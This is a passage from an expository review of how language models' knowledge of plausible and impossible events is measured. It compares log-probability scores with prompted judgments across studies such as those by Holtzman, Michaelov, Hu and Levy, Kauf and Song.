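| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction lowered accuracy on the last two sets. GPT-2 wrote HellaSwag's wrong answers, and many are on topic but odd in themselves. An answer's probability without the question helps to detect this oddness, but the correction divides that probability out. In ARC Easy, many right answers seem to be stock phrases, so a high probability without the question is also a useful clue. The correction carries the same risk in tests of plausibility, where a tester may want to penalize an answer that is implausible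 whatever the question.

Holtzman and colleagues also removed the competition between wordings in COPA by reversing the items. The original version compares two endings of "The bar closed because", such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The reversed version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". Different wordings can't compete because the scored words are the same in both cases. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to about −20, making the ending about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, the log-probability was about −12 with either time.

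They conclude that surface form competition is the main reason uncorrected scores do worse. Their overall results support this less clearly than the example does. Reversing COPA raised the accuracy of the summed log-probability by four points in a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters, but it lowered accuracy slightly in the two largest GPT-3 models. The reversed items may read less naturally, which could hide some of the benefit. But the correction raised accuracy by four or five points in those two models, so it may do more than remove competition.

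Surface form competition can also affect pairs of sentences, because an event's probability is divided among its possible wordings, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The nanny gave the boy lessons." If the nanny and the boy are swapped, the new sentence has matching alternatives, so the effect is probably similar for both sentences. If a word is substituted instead, the effect can differ, since one event may have a standard phrasing and the other several. Kauf and colleagues found weak correlations between scores for near-synonymous sentences, which shows how much wording affects the scores.

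### Putting more probability on the listed answers

If competition from unlisted wordings is the problem, making a model put more of its probability on the listed answers should raise accuracy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They added up the probabilities of the listed answers, and the remainder is the most that other wordings could have taken. Competition can't change the result if this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

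The simplest way to reduce the probability that goes to unlisted answers is to show the model the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included lettered options and one solved example, every model assigned nearly 100% of the probability to the listed answers.

Accuracy did not consistently rise with the probability on the listed answers. Two base models, Curie (a small GPT-3 model) and OPT with 30 billion parameters, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, which was also when the listed answers got the least probability. Flan-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training, needed the options in the prompt to do well. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the correlation between accuracy and the probability on the listed answers was −0.84 for Curie and 0.98 for text-davinci-003.

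On average, showing the models the MMLU options without the question raised the total probability of the listed answers from 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed close to guessing. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 points but raised accuracy by 12. The options show which strings are allowed, and the question helps a model choose among them.

The correction by Holtzman and colleagues always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the answer options, but it usually lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models when the prompt included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the options and using a correction for base models, and showing lettered options without a correction for instruction-tuned models. All six models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, and they had no strictly comparable base and instruction-tuned versions, so their results can't isolate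 the effect of instruction tuning.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, ran a similar test using the next words people had supplied for 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched people's answers best, but when about 75% of people gave the same word, the model gave it a probability of only about 25%. Jacobs and Grobol then rescaled the model's probabilities so that those for the words people had given added up to one. This barely strengthened the relationship between the model's probabilities and people's answers, and the model still usually gave those words too little probability. So probability lost to words that nobody gave explains little of the mismatch. Competition between synonyms among people's own answers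 could still play a part, because rescaling doesn't merge them.

Testers can avoid most of this competition by fixing the form of the answer. Katz scores only a digit on a rating scale or the letters "T" and "F", keeps the formatting and spacing consistent, and repeats the test with other answer formats, without applying a correction. Fixing the form requires a prompt that asks for a rating or a label, so it doesn't help with scoring the sentences themselves.

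### Related words

Words related to the topic of a sentence are more probable than unrelated ones, whether or not they make sense. For example, language models tend to give the impossible sentence "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the odd but possible "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", because "brake" is related to cars and "explorer" is not.

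Michaelov and colleagues designed their 2025 study to separate relatedness from possibility and typicality, which usually go together. The English sentences came from an experiment on how people process sentences. For the opening "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", the five endings were:

- doctor: possible, typical and related
- patient: possible, unlikely and related
- guest: possible, unlikely and unrelated
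- medication: impossible and related
- stamp: impossible and unrelated

The impossible endings all put a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one. The researchers tested base models from ten families. They report testing 35 models, but their appendix lists scores for 40. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the listed models.

| Ending that should score higher | Ending that should score lower | Accuracy in English |
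|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95–100% |
| doctor | guest | 94–100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% |
| doctor | patient | 70–90% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% |

In the last row, relatedness favours the impossible sentence, and every model scored below 50%. Guessing on 154 pairs would rarely give less than about 42%, so almost all the models systematically ranked the impossible sentence higher. Results were similar in Mandarin, where the 25 models trained on the language scored between 22% and 50% on the 57 pairs of this kind.

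The models had still learned something about possibility. In two of the comparisons, both words are related (patient and medication) or both are unrelated (guest and stamp), so relatedness gives little help. Accuracy there was between 68% and 85%, well above chance. When possibility and relatedness conflict, however, relatedness has a stronger effect on the probabilities. A score from items that don't control for relatedness could therefore overstate or understate what a model has learned about possibility.

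Michaelov and colleagues then tested whether the problem goes away with scale, using ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each at 20 points in training. On the other comparisons, accuracy generally improved with training, and the largest models finished with the highest scores. On the guest and medication comparison, accuracy never rose above chance, and in the larger models it tended to get worse with training. The main set of models had a similar pattern, with Gemma (7 billion parameters) scoring 41% and the newer Gemma 2 (9 billion) scoring 17%. Larger models seem to get better at using relatedness as well as typicality. But none of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens in the much larger models of 2026.

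People are also sensitive to how related a word is to its context. In an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues, participants read about a visit to an art museum that ended with waiting in a long line. Neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" made sense in place of "line", but participants' processing of "painting" showed signs that they had partly expected it. Expecting related words is usually useful for people and models, but it causes errors when a tester treats expectation as a judgment of what is possible.

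The sentences cover only one kind of impossibility, and readers could take some of them figuratively. Figurative readings are unlikely to explain the English results, though, because people rated the impossible English sentences as less plausible than the possible ones.

### Why two studies reached different verdicts

Hu and colleagues found that language models' probabilities separate improbable from impossible events, while Michaelov and colleagues found that models can't reliably distinguish the two. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the studies' test items.

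Hu and colleagues did not vary relatedness separately from possibility, and the two often go together in their published examples. For washing your hair, the improbable ending is "detergent", the impossible one "a rainbow" and the inconceivable one "applause". Detergent is closely related to washing, while rainbows and applause are not, so a model that tracked only relatedness would rank these three correctly. Some other items are harder to explain this way, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, since freezers and cakes both belong in a kitchen.

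The two studies also use different kinds of impossible events. Most of those in the study by Hu and colleagues break a physical law, while those in the other study put a lifeless thing in a role that requires a living one. People's sorting of the events showed that many of the improbable ones in the study by Hu and colleagues are quite ordinary, while the other study includes strange ones, such as an explorer handing out parking tickets.

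Their results are compatible with the matched comparisons in the other study. Probabilities carry information about possibility, which shows when the endings are equally related to the context or when relatedness favors the possible one. A direct test would extend the items by Hu and colleagues with endings where relatedness and possibility conflict. For example, it could compare baking a cake inside a recipe, which is related but impossible, with baking one inside a steel helmet, which is unrelated but possible.

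Lepori and colleagues recorded a model's internal state at the full stop of each sentence written by Hu and colleagues. They averaged the differences between the states for two categories, such as improbable and inconceivable, to get a direction that separates them. To rank a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's state lay further along this direction. They tested this on the collection that Michaelov and colleagues had used for English, including pairs in which related words favour the wrong sentence. In the larger models, the directions ranked pairs as well as or better than sentence probability did, even on the misleading pairs alone.

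This suggests that some errors come from the score and not from a lack of knowledge. A model can hold information about possibility that its sentence probabilities only partly reflect. In smaller models, however, sentence probability separated probable events from inconceivable ones better than the internal directions did.

### What item design can remove

Swapping two words in a sentence controls for how related the words are, as well as for their frequency and length, because both versions contain the same words. Relatedness is therefore unlikely to explain why the models tested by Kauf and colleagues did better on impossible swaps than on unlikely ones. However, a swap can test only what a model knows about who does what to whom, so it can't test whether the model knows that actors win awards more often than battles.

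Testing this requires substituting a word, and the best control is to use each word as both the plausible and the implausible choice. A tester could add "The mechanic polished the car" and "The mechanic polished the opal" to the jeweller pair. The frequency of "car" then favours the wrong sentence for the jeweller and the right one for the mechanic. The tester can also score the same ending after two openings, as in the reversed version of COPA, so that the effects of the ending's frequency, length and wording cancel out. EWoK, the test of basic world knowledge, pairs contexts and endings this way.

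Researchers can't always find an opening that makes an ending conceivable. Hu and colleagues could not find one for baking inside "a sigh", so they controlled for the frequency of the endings statistically. Matching words by length can also fail, because two words with the same number of tokens in one model may have different numbers in another.

No choice of items removes reporting bias or makes the other possible wordings of two events exactly comparable. Relatedness is also hard to remove completely. Michaelov and colleagues include no endings that are typical but unrelated, and few such endings may exist. "Doctor" is related to "disease" because doctors treat diseases, so a test that removed all relatedness would also remove some of the evidence that a doctor is a plausible discoverer of a cure.

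## What a prompted judgment measures

Testers can avoid many of the errors in sentence scores by asking the model which event is more plausible. The answer "1" is the same token whether sentence 1 is about an opal or a car, so the frequency of "car" no longer directly affects the result. But a correct answer then also depends on abilities unrelated to knowledge of the events.

### Steps in answering

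Suppose a prompt lists the two nanny sentences as 1 and 2, asks "Which sentence is more plausible?" and requests a number. To answer correctly, a model has to:

1. Treat the text as a question that needs an answer. A base model has only learned to continue text, and a list of two sentences could just as well continue with a third.
2. Interpret "plausible" as a question about events. A model that took it to mean "well written" would have no reason to prefer either nanny sentence.
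3. Work out how plausible each event is and compare the two.
4. Give the answer in the required form, with the number that belongs to the chosen sentence.

Only the comparison in the middle requires event knowledge, but a failure at any point can produce a wrong answer.

The last step often causes errors because models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model answers by position, its accuracy measures the strength of that preference instead of its knowledge. A model that always answers "1" would score 100% if the tester always listed the plausible sentence first, and 50% if the tester showed every pair in both orders. The Ukrainian study therefore uses both orders and reports how consistent the answers are.

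Testers can record either the free answer, which is the model's written reply, or the answer probabilities, which the model assigns to the possible answers. Kauf and colleagues used answer probabilities for most of their prompts. Neither is a score for the sentences themselves, and the two can disagree. For example, an instruction-tuned model might be most likely to begin its reply with "The", as in "The second sentence is more plausible". The tester would then be comparing two small probabilities, perhaps 0.03 for "1" and 0.02 for "2", and the higher one might not match the reply the model would have written. A free answer also lets the model write out its reasoning before it chooses, which it can't do if the tester reads the probabilities straight after the question.

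### Hu and Levy's four experiments

Hu and Levy compared answer probabilities with direct measurements in four experiments. They tested six models from 2023 or earlier: three sizes of Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion parameters), OpenAI's GPT-3 model text-curie-001, and its GPT-3.5 models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

| Task | Materials | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the true word |
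| Choose the more likely of two words | 395 DTFit pairs | Which word is more probable |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 pairs that test grammar | Which sentence is more probable |
| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable |

The researchers wrote three prompts without solved examples for each task. In the plausibility task, the simple question asks whether "arrow" or "interview" is more likely to come next, and then gives "The archer released the". The instruction tells the model that it is a helpful writing assistant before asking the same question. The complex question gives the unfinished sentence first, then asks about the two words, and ends with "Answer:". For tasks with two options, the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the options.

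Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Prompts worked better when they showed both grammar sentences together than when they showed one at a time, at least for the models that scored above chance. This suggests that a contrast between two sentences helps even with prompting.

There were exceptions. In word prediction, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the complex question. So did the two GPT-3.5 models in the plausibility task, the one closest to the nanny test. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, text-davinci-003 chose the better sentence about 80% of the time when prompted, but assigned it a higher probability only about 60% of the time. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mainly for English may have trouble scoring a Chinese sentence with nothing before it, and that the Chinese text in the prompt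 may have helped.

The researchers also checked whether the two methods agreed on individual items. In word prediction they correlated the log-probabilities of the true word. In the other tasks they correlated the size of the preference for the correct option. The table shows the averages over the six models.

| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
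| Choose between two words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judge one sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Choose between two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that agreement weakens as the prompt and the task move away from next-word prediction. The format of the prompts explains much of this weakening. In the first two tasks, the simple question and the instruction both end with the unfinished sentence, so the model is still continuing "The archer released the", with extra text in front. In the grammar tasks, the model has to produce "Yes", "No", "1" or "2", which are not part of the sentence.

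The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. For the two GPT-3.5 models, the complex question agreed best with the direct measurement of plausibility. Its correlations were 0.55 and 0.50, compared with 0.34 to 0.44 for the other prompts. These models also did relatively well with that prompt, so the averages partly reflect how badly weaker models handled it. For text-curie-001, the correlation was only 0.06.

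Hu and Levy conclude only that a model's failure on a prompt can't prove it lacks the knowledge, but researchers cite the result as a reason to avoid prompts. For example, *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) gives it as the reason for measuring token probabilities instead of asking models for evaluations.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Hu and Levy propose that if the distinction applies to language models at all, the probabilities a model assigns to strings correspond to its competence, and its answers to prompts correspond to its performance.

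The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. People struggle with sentences like "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" because their working memory is limited, and they often succeed when they have more time. According to Katzir, a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so a wrong answer shows a flaw in that competence, and "further time and resources are of no use". As Hu and Levy understand his argument, a model's architecture, parameters and input fully determine its next-word probabilities, so nothing like tiredness or distraction can keep its output from reflecting its knowledge.

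*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that a comparison is fair only if it allows for the constraints on each participant. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language in case his vocal tract was the only obstacle to language, but he still failed to learn the grammar. Firestone wrote mainly about image classifiers, but researchers can test language models the same way, by removing a constraint unrelated to the ability and seeing whether the failure remains.

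Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at verb agreement in deeply nested sentences. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

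Millière and Rathkopf also give evidence against the claim that extra resources can't help. Letting a model write intermediate steps often turns a wrong answer into a right one. Their most relevant example is Huginn, a model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before it predicts a word. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions, the model gives "jars" a higher log-probability than "glow sticks". With more repetitions, the order reverses, although the model's parameters and the sentence stay the same.

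This example is also a problem for Hu and Levy's proposal, because the quantity that changes is the probability score of a plausible completion. If more computation can reverse a score, the score is a kind of performance too. Most models do a fixed amount of computation per token, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, but a low score could still mean that the model needed more steps.

"The nanny tutored the boy" and a question about that sentence are different texts, and a model can handle the first well and the second badly, or the reverse. Katzir is right that a model normally assigns the same probabilities every time it receives the same text, but this argument gives no reason to treat a failure on the question as a failure of event knowledge. A better way to decide whether event knowledge is missing is to vary the test, as Firestone recommends, and see which failures persist.

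### Small models and task demands

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the concept of task demands from research on children. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, such as that of understanding the question. Reducing task demands doesn't necessarily make a test easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without changing what it measures, while putting the same sums into a story adds reading as a task demand.

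They expected such demands to hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 base models from 2024 or earlier, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in two comparisons. The first compared having models write the answer to a reasoning problem with only requiring them to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The second compared asking models about a word or sentence with measuring its probability directly.

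The demand gap is the difference in performance between the easier and harder formats. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured it in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 75% accuracy equals a rise from 75% to 90%, because each triples the ratio (1 to 3, then 3 to 9). This makes it fairer to compare weak models with nearly perfect ones.

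The gap shrank significantly with model size in three of the four tasks (number patterns, word prediction and grammar), though the result for grammar was only just significant (p = 0.046). The exception was a set of trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The right answer is $1.50, but the larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer even when they only had to choose between answers.

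The researchers also tested OLMo at ten stages of its training. Its abilities at number patterns and word prediction showed up earlier in training with the easier formats than with the harder ones. A tester who relied on questions would therefore have concluded that OLMo gained those abilities later than it did.

The design makes large gaps between probability scores and prompted judgments more likely, because base models have had no training in answering questions and each prompted task used only one wording. The Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance on the grammar prompt at every size, so their answers are almost no evidence of what they had learned. None of the four tasks was about events, but earlier that year Kauf and colleagues had found that probabilities had a similar advantage on pairs of plausible and implausible sentences.

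### Whether answers reflect a model's own probabilities

If a prompted answer is an imperfect report of a model's probabilities, it should match that model's probabilities better than another model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models from four families. The models had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and some were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random initialization.

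For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, the researchers calculated two preferences:

Direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Prompted preference = ½ [log P("1" | S₁ first) − log P("2" | S₁ first) + log P("2" | S₂ first) − log P("1" | S₂ first)]

The second formula cancels a constant preference for one position. Suppose a model's log-probabilities favour S₁ by 1 and the answer "1" by 3. The prompted preference for S₁ is 1 + 3 = 4 when S₁ comes first and 1 − 3 = −2 when it comes second, so the average is 1, the true value. Scoring each order as right or wrong would give one right answer out of two, the score expected from guessing. The researchers also ended each prompt with "My answer is" because earlier work had found that the first token of an instruction-tuned model's reply often doesn't match its full answer.

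Both methods were accurate on 1,048 pairs of English sentences that test grammar, although probabilities did better for models below 70 billion parameters and prompts above that size. But the two methods often failed on different pairs. Two methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs even if their errors were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

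To test for introspection, Song and colleagues correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model, using 294 pairs on which the models disagreed. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the researchers accounted for similarity, its answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

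They repeated the test with word prediction, which is closer to what models learn in pretraining. They used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. The last two have no correct continuation, so models couldn't agree on them just by knowing the right answer. Again, they found no sign that a model's answers reflected special access to its own probabilities.

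This is a strict test, because two models that differ only in their random starting numbers assign very similar probabilities. Even if a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they would match the other model's probabilities almost as well. The choice of contested pairs also keeps the correlations low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently. Binder and colleagues had earlier reported that models could predict their own behaviour after training for that purpose, but Song and colleagues suggest that the earlier work didn't fully control for similarity between models.

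The result complicates the proposal to treat prompted answers as performance and probabilities as competence. If prompted answers reflected the same knowledge as probabilities, with added noise, the noise should disappear in large models that understand the questions well. Song and colleagues describe the knowledge behind the answers as real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities. Their experiments concern grammar and word choice, and nobody has run the same test on plausibility. If the two kinds of knowledge are also distinct for plausibility, a model could rank the nanny pair correctly by one method and wrongly by the other without either result being a measurement error.

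### Two comparisons from 2026

Hu is an author of all three of these studies, so comparisons by other groups are useful. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Probability versus Prompting*, used minimal pairs to test politeness in Hindi and Korean, where the form of one word has to match another that may be far away in the sentence. They found that models did clearly better when scored by their probabilities than when prompted. Larger models that they could only prompt did no better than smaller ones whose probabilities they could read.

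Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a different result for implied meaning. People who hear "The movie is good" often infer that it is not excellent, because the speaker could have said "excellent". The inference is weaker for other pairs, such as "warm" and "hot". Cho tested 60 such pairs, each in 100 sentences, on three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, a family of instruction-tuned models from 2024 with up to seven billion parameters.

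Cho's direct measurement compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The prompts adapted Hu and Levy's three formats and asked which sentence follows from the first. Cho concludes that neither method is consistently better, but the direct measurement was less accurate in nearly every condition. The correlations between the methods were weak, from −0.15 to 0.27.

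Both methods in this comparison have problems. One of the two candidate sentences contains an extra word, "not", which tends to lower its total probability whatever the model has learned about implied meaning. The prompts that offered both sentences always listed the one with the inference as option 1, so a model that always answered "1" would get a perfect score. The Qwen models did nearly that well in several conditions, and in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt their results barely varied across the 60 word pairs. People's inferences do vary, so 100% is not the right target. Cho recognises that high accuracy in this format needn't mean better reasoning.

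The experiment doesn't show that prompts are better at revealing implied meaning. Hu and Levy mostly took their materials from existing sets of matched pairs, which are best suited to comparing probabilities.

### The case for prompting

Some questions can't be answered by comparing sentence probabilities, such as Hu and Levy's example of which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical. A sentence's probability depends on both properties, but a prompt can be worded to target just one. Researchers can also prompt the model to explain its answer or to reason before giving it.

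A second argument is that researchers test people by asking them. The human ratings for EventsAdapt and DTFit are answers to explicit questions, and linguists have long relied on people's judgments of sentences. Song and colleagues describe Dentella, Leivada and others as holding that models should be tested with the same methods as people. On this view, it is unfair to ask people for a judgment but credit a model for a small difference in probability that it might never express.

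Asking a person and a model the same question doesn't make it the same test, because an adult who rates sentences understands the question and a small model may not. Leivada (2024), who favours prompting, warns that a task that indicates a general ability in people may not indicate the same ability in a model. That warning applies to answers as much as to probabilities. A model that correctly answers a question about nannies may just have learned how such questions usually go, which is less of a concern with a person's answer.

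Prompting also has practical advantages. It works on closed models, and Hu and Levy add that it lets linguists and other specialists run tests without much technical skill.

Finally, chatbot users see a model's answers, not its sentence probabilities. A company testing whether a model will notice an implausible claim in an insurance report needs it to understand the request, find the claim and say that something is wrong. Misreading the question or favouring the first option would be a fault in the product. A high probability score for the plausible version of the claim would be little help if the model failed to flag the implausible one.

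## The argument that probability scores are more robust than prompts

In their 2024 study, Kauf and colleagues argued that probability scores, although imperfect, are a more dependable measure of plausibility than simple prompts. Their argument has four premises:

- Every model that predicts text assigns a probability to every sentence, so one test works on all of them.
- The tester compares the sentences themselves, so there is no question to word.
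- Different models get similar accuracy from their scores, while their answers to the same prompt vary widely.
- Instruction tuning leaves the scores largely intact, so the test still works on the kind of model that most people use.

The original evidence came from three small models from 2023. Later tests support the argument in small models but weaken it in large instruction-tuned ones.

### Three models and four prompts

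Kauf and colleagues scored the EventsAdapt and DTFit pairs with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with seven billion parameters. The table shows how often the plausible sentence got the higher probability score.

| | Unlikely events (EventsAdapt) | Impossible events (EventsAdapt) | Less typical events (DTFit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 99% |
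| Mistral, base | 82% | 95% | 91% |
| Mistral, tuned | 73% | 93% | 93% |
| Falcon, base | 79% | 97% | 92% |
| Falcon, tuned | 74% | 94% | 91% |
| MPT, base | 71% | 93% | 93% |
| MPT, tuned | 71% | 93% | 93% |

All six models did far better than chance on every set, and all did worst on the unlikely events. People did better than the models in every case except one, where the base version of Falcon came statistically close to people on the impossible events.

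The researchers then gave the same models four prompts. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all of them, in both versions. Mistral sometimes did well, for example on the unlikely events.

| Method | Expected from guessing | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability score | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Choose the more plausible of two numbered sentences | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Read a definition of plausibility, then answer yes or no about a sentence | 50% | 50% | 50% |
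| Rate a sentence from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Answer yes or no about a sentence, with no definition | 25% | 14% | 46% |

Kauf and colleagues call the prompting results "hit-or-miss", and the table supports them. A tester who picked the yes-or-no question with a definition would have concluded that tuned Mistral couldn't tell plausible events from unlikely ones. Small changes of wording mattered less than the type of question. Replacing "is plausible" with "makes sense" or "is likely" gave much the same pattern, and so did letting the model write freely instead of restricting it to the permitted answers.

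Prompting also matched people less well when the sentences had a context. The researchers compared each model's responses to the canary items with people's, using a measure on which 1 means an identical pattern. Scores were 0.40 to 0.51 for the log-probability of the critical word, but only 0.13 to 0.30 when the tuned models were asked whether the sentence made sense, although their answers broadly followed the pattern of people's judgments.

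The strongest evidence against the argument comes from the same experiment. When prompted to choose between two sentences, tuned Mistral got 84% of the unlikely events right, 11 points more than with its probability scores and about the same as the base version's 82%. Tuning therefore seems to have made Mistral's scores less accurate without removing its ability to tell the events apart, which only the prompt revealed.

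Kauf and colleagues accept that a prompt made for a particular model and task may beat the raw score. Their claim is about "naive" prompts, which are plain questions with no solved examples, based on the instructions given to human raters. The main limits they name are that all the sentences were English and no model had more than seven billion parameters.

### What every model provides

Every text-predicting model assigns probabilities to text, but companies withhold those of most closed models, so researchers can now prompt more of the leading models than they can score.

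Every model assigns a sentence a probability, but that probability may also not mean the same thing in each model. A sentence standing alone is ordinary input for a base model. For an instruction-tuned model, "The nanny tutored the boy" with no request before it is unlike most of the text in its later training. *FreqBLiMP*, the 2026 test of grammar with rare words, suggests that for such a model, a bare sentence's probability may reflect the patterns of dialogue more than the property under test.

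### Choosing a scoring rule

Log-probability scoring doesn't require the tester to word a question, but the tester still has to choose how to calculate the score. The tester must decide whether to sum or average the log probabilities, whether to score the whole sentence or one word, and whether to correct for frequency. These choices can change the result as much as a prompt's wording does.

*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compared several rules on the same models and the same English grammar pairs from BLiMP. The table gives the accuracy of three base models.

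| Method | Llama 3 | Yi 1.5 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 83.2% | 86.8% | 85.4% |
| Average log-probability per token | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Summed log-probability, with the sentence inside a template | 85.7% | 87.4% | 87.9% |
| Prompt to choose between A and B | 68.0% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| Probability of "Yes" or "No" to a question about each sentence | 76.3% | 78.2% | 87.2% |

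Switching from the sum to the average lowered these models' accuracy by 9 to 11 points. Switching from the sum to the A-or-B prompt reduced Qwen2's accuracy by about as much, so a tester who used the average would have found no advantage for scores over that prompt in this model. Putting the sentence inside a template, which requires choosing some wording, raised accuracy slightly. These results concern grammar, where the two sentences in a pair can differ in length. In a swapped plausibility pair, the sum and the average give the same ranking, so the choice between them does not affect accuracy.

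The choice of rule can matter more when the options contain different words. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, compared five ways of getting an answer from a model. Their questions tested understanding of irony, metaphor, humour and similar uses of language, with two to five possible interpretations of each remark. The methods were:

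- letting the model write an answer, which the researchers then classified by hand
- scoring the words of each option after the question (string scoring)
- listing the options with labels such as A and B and scoring the labels (label scoring)
- having the model rate each option on a five-point scale
- comparing numerical representations of the question and each option

String scoring alone had five variants, including a plain probability, a length-corrected average, and a probability corrected for how likely the option was without the question.

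Tsvilodub and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a three-billion-parameter Flan-T5. Label scoring worked best for all of them except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which did best when it wrote its own answers and did better with string scoring than with label scoring. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied with the kind of question. The choice of method mattered most for the models that did worst overall.

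Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that because results vary with the scoring rule, researchers have too much freedom to try several rules and report the most flattering one. Small tests make this problem worse. On 129 pairs, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 75% will typically vary by about four percentage points either way by chance, so the best of several rules will often look better than it is. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that researchers could commit to an analysis before seeing the results.

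Their experiment weakens the claim that probabilities are free of arbitrary choices, but it doesn't show that scores are as arbitrary as prompts. They scored every string after a task description and a question, so they did not test bare sentences. A tester can also apply the same scoring rule to every model, and there are few enough rules to report results for all of them, whereas nobody can list every way of asking a question.

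### Agreement between models

The six models in the experiment by Kauf and colleagues had similar accuracy when tested with probability scores, and apart from small differences, the three sets of pairs had the same order of difficulty for every model. This is evidence of robustness in one sense, because a tester would have drawn the same conclusion from any of the models. But models with similar accuracy may succeed on different pairs.

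Agreement between models is also weak evidence of correctness when they share a source of error. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so they are likely to pick up the same biases. For example, in the experiment on related words, every English model did worse than chance on the pairs in which relatedness favoured the impossible event.

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, provide a better test of this problem, because their materials remove some of the usual errors and cover many kinds of knowledge. Each item in EWoK, which they revised in 2025, has two contexts and two target sentences:

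- Context 1: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left."
- Context 2: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right."
- Target 1: "The piano is right of Ali."
- Target 2: "The piano is left of Ali."

Target 1 fits only context 1, and target 2 fits only context 2. The tester therefore checks two inequalities:

P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2)

P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1)

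The model gets half a point for each inequality it satisfies. Each inequality compares the same target after different contexts, so the target's wording cancels out. A model also can't succeed by remembering that one sentence is plausible, as it could with a fox chasing a rabbit, because each target is plausible in one context and implausible in the other.

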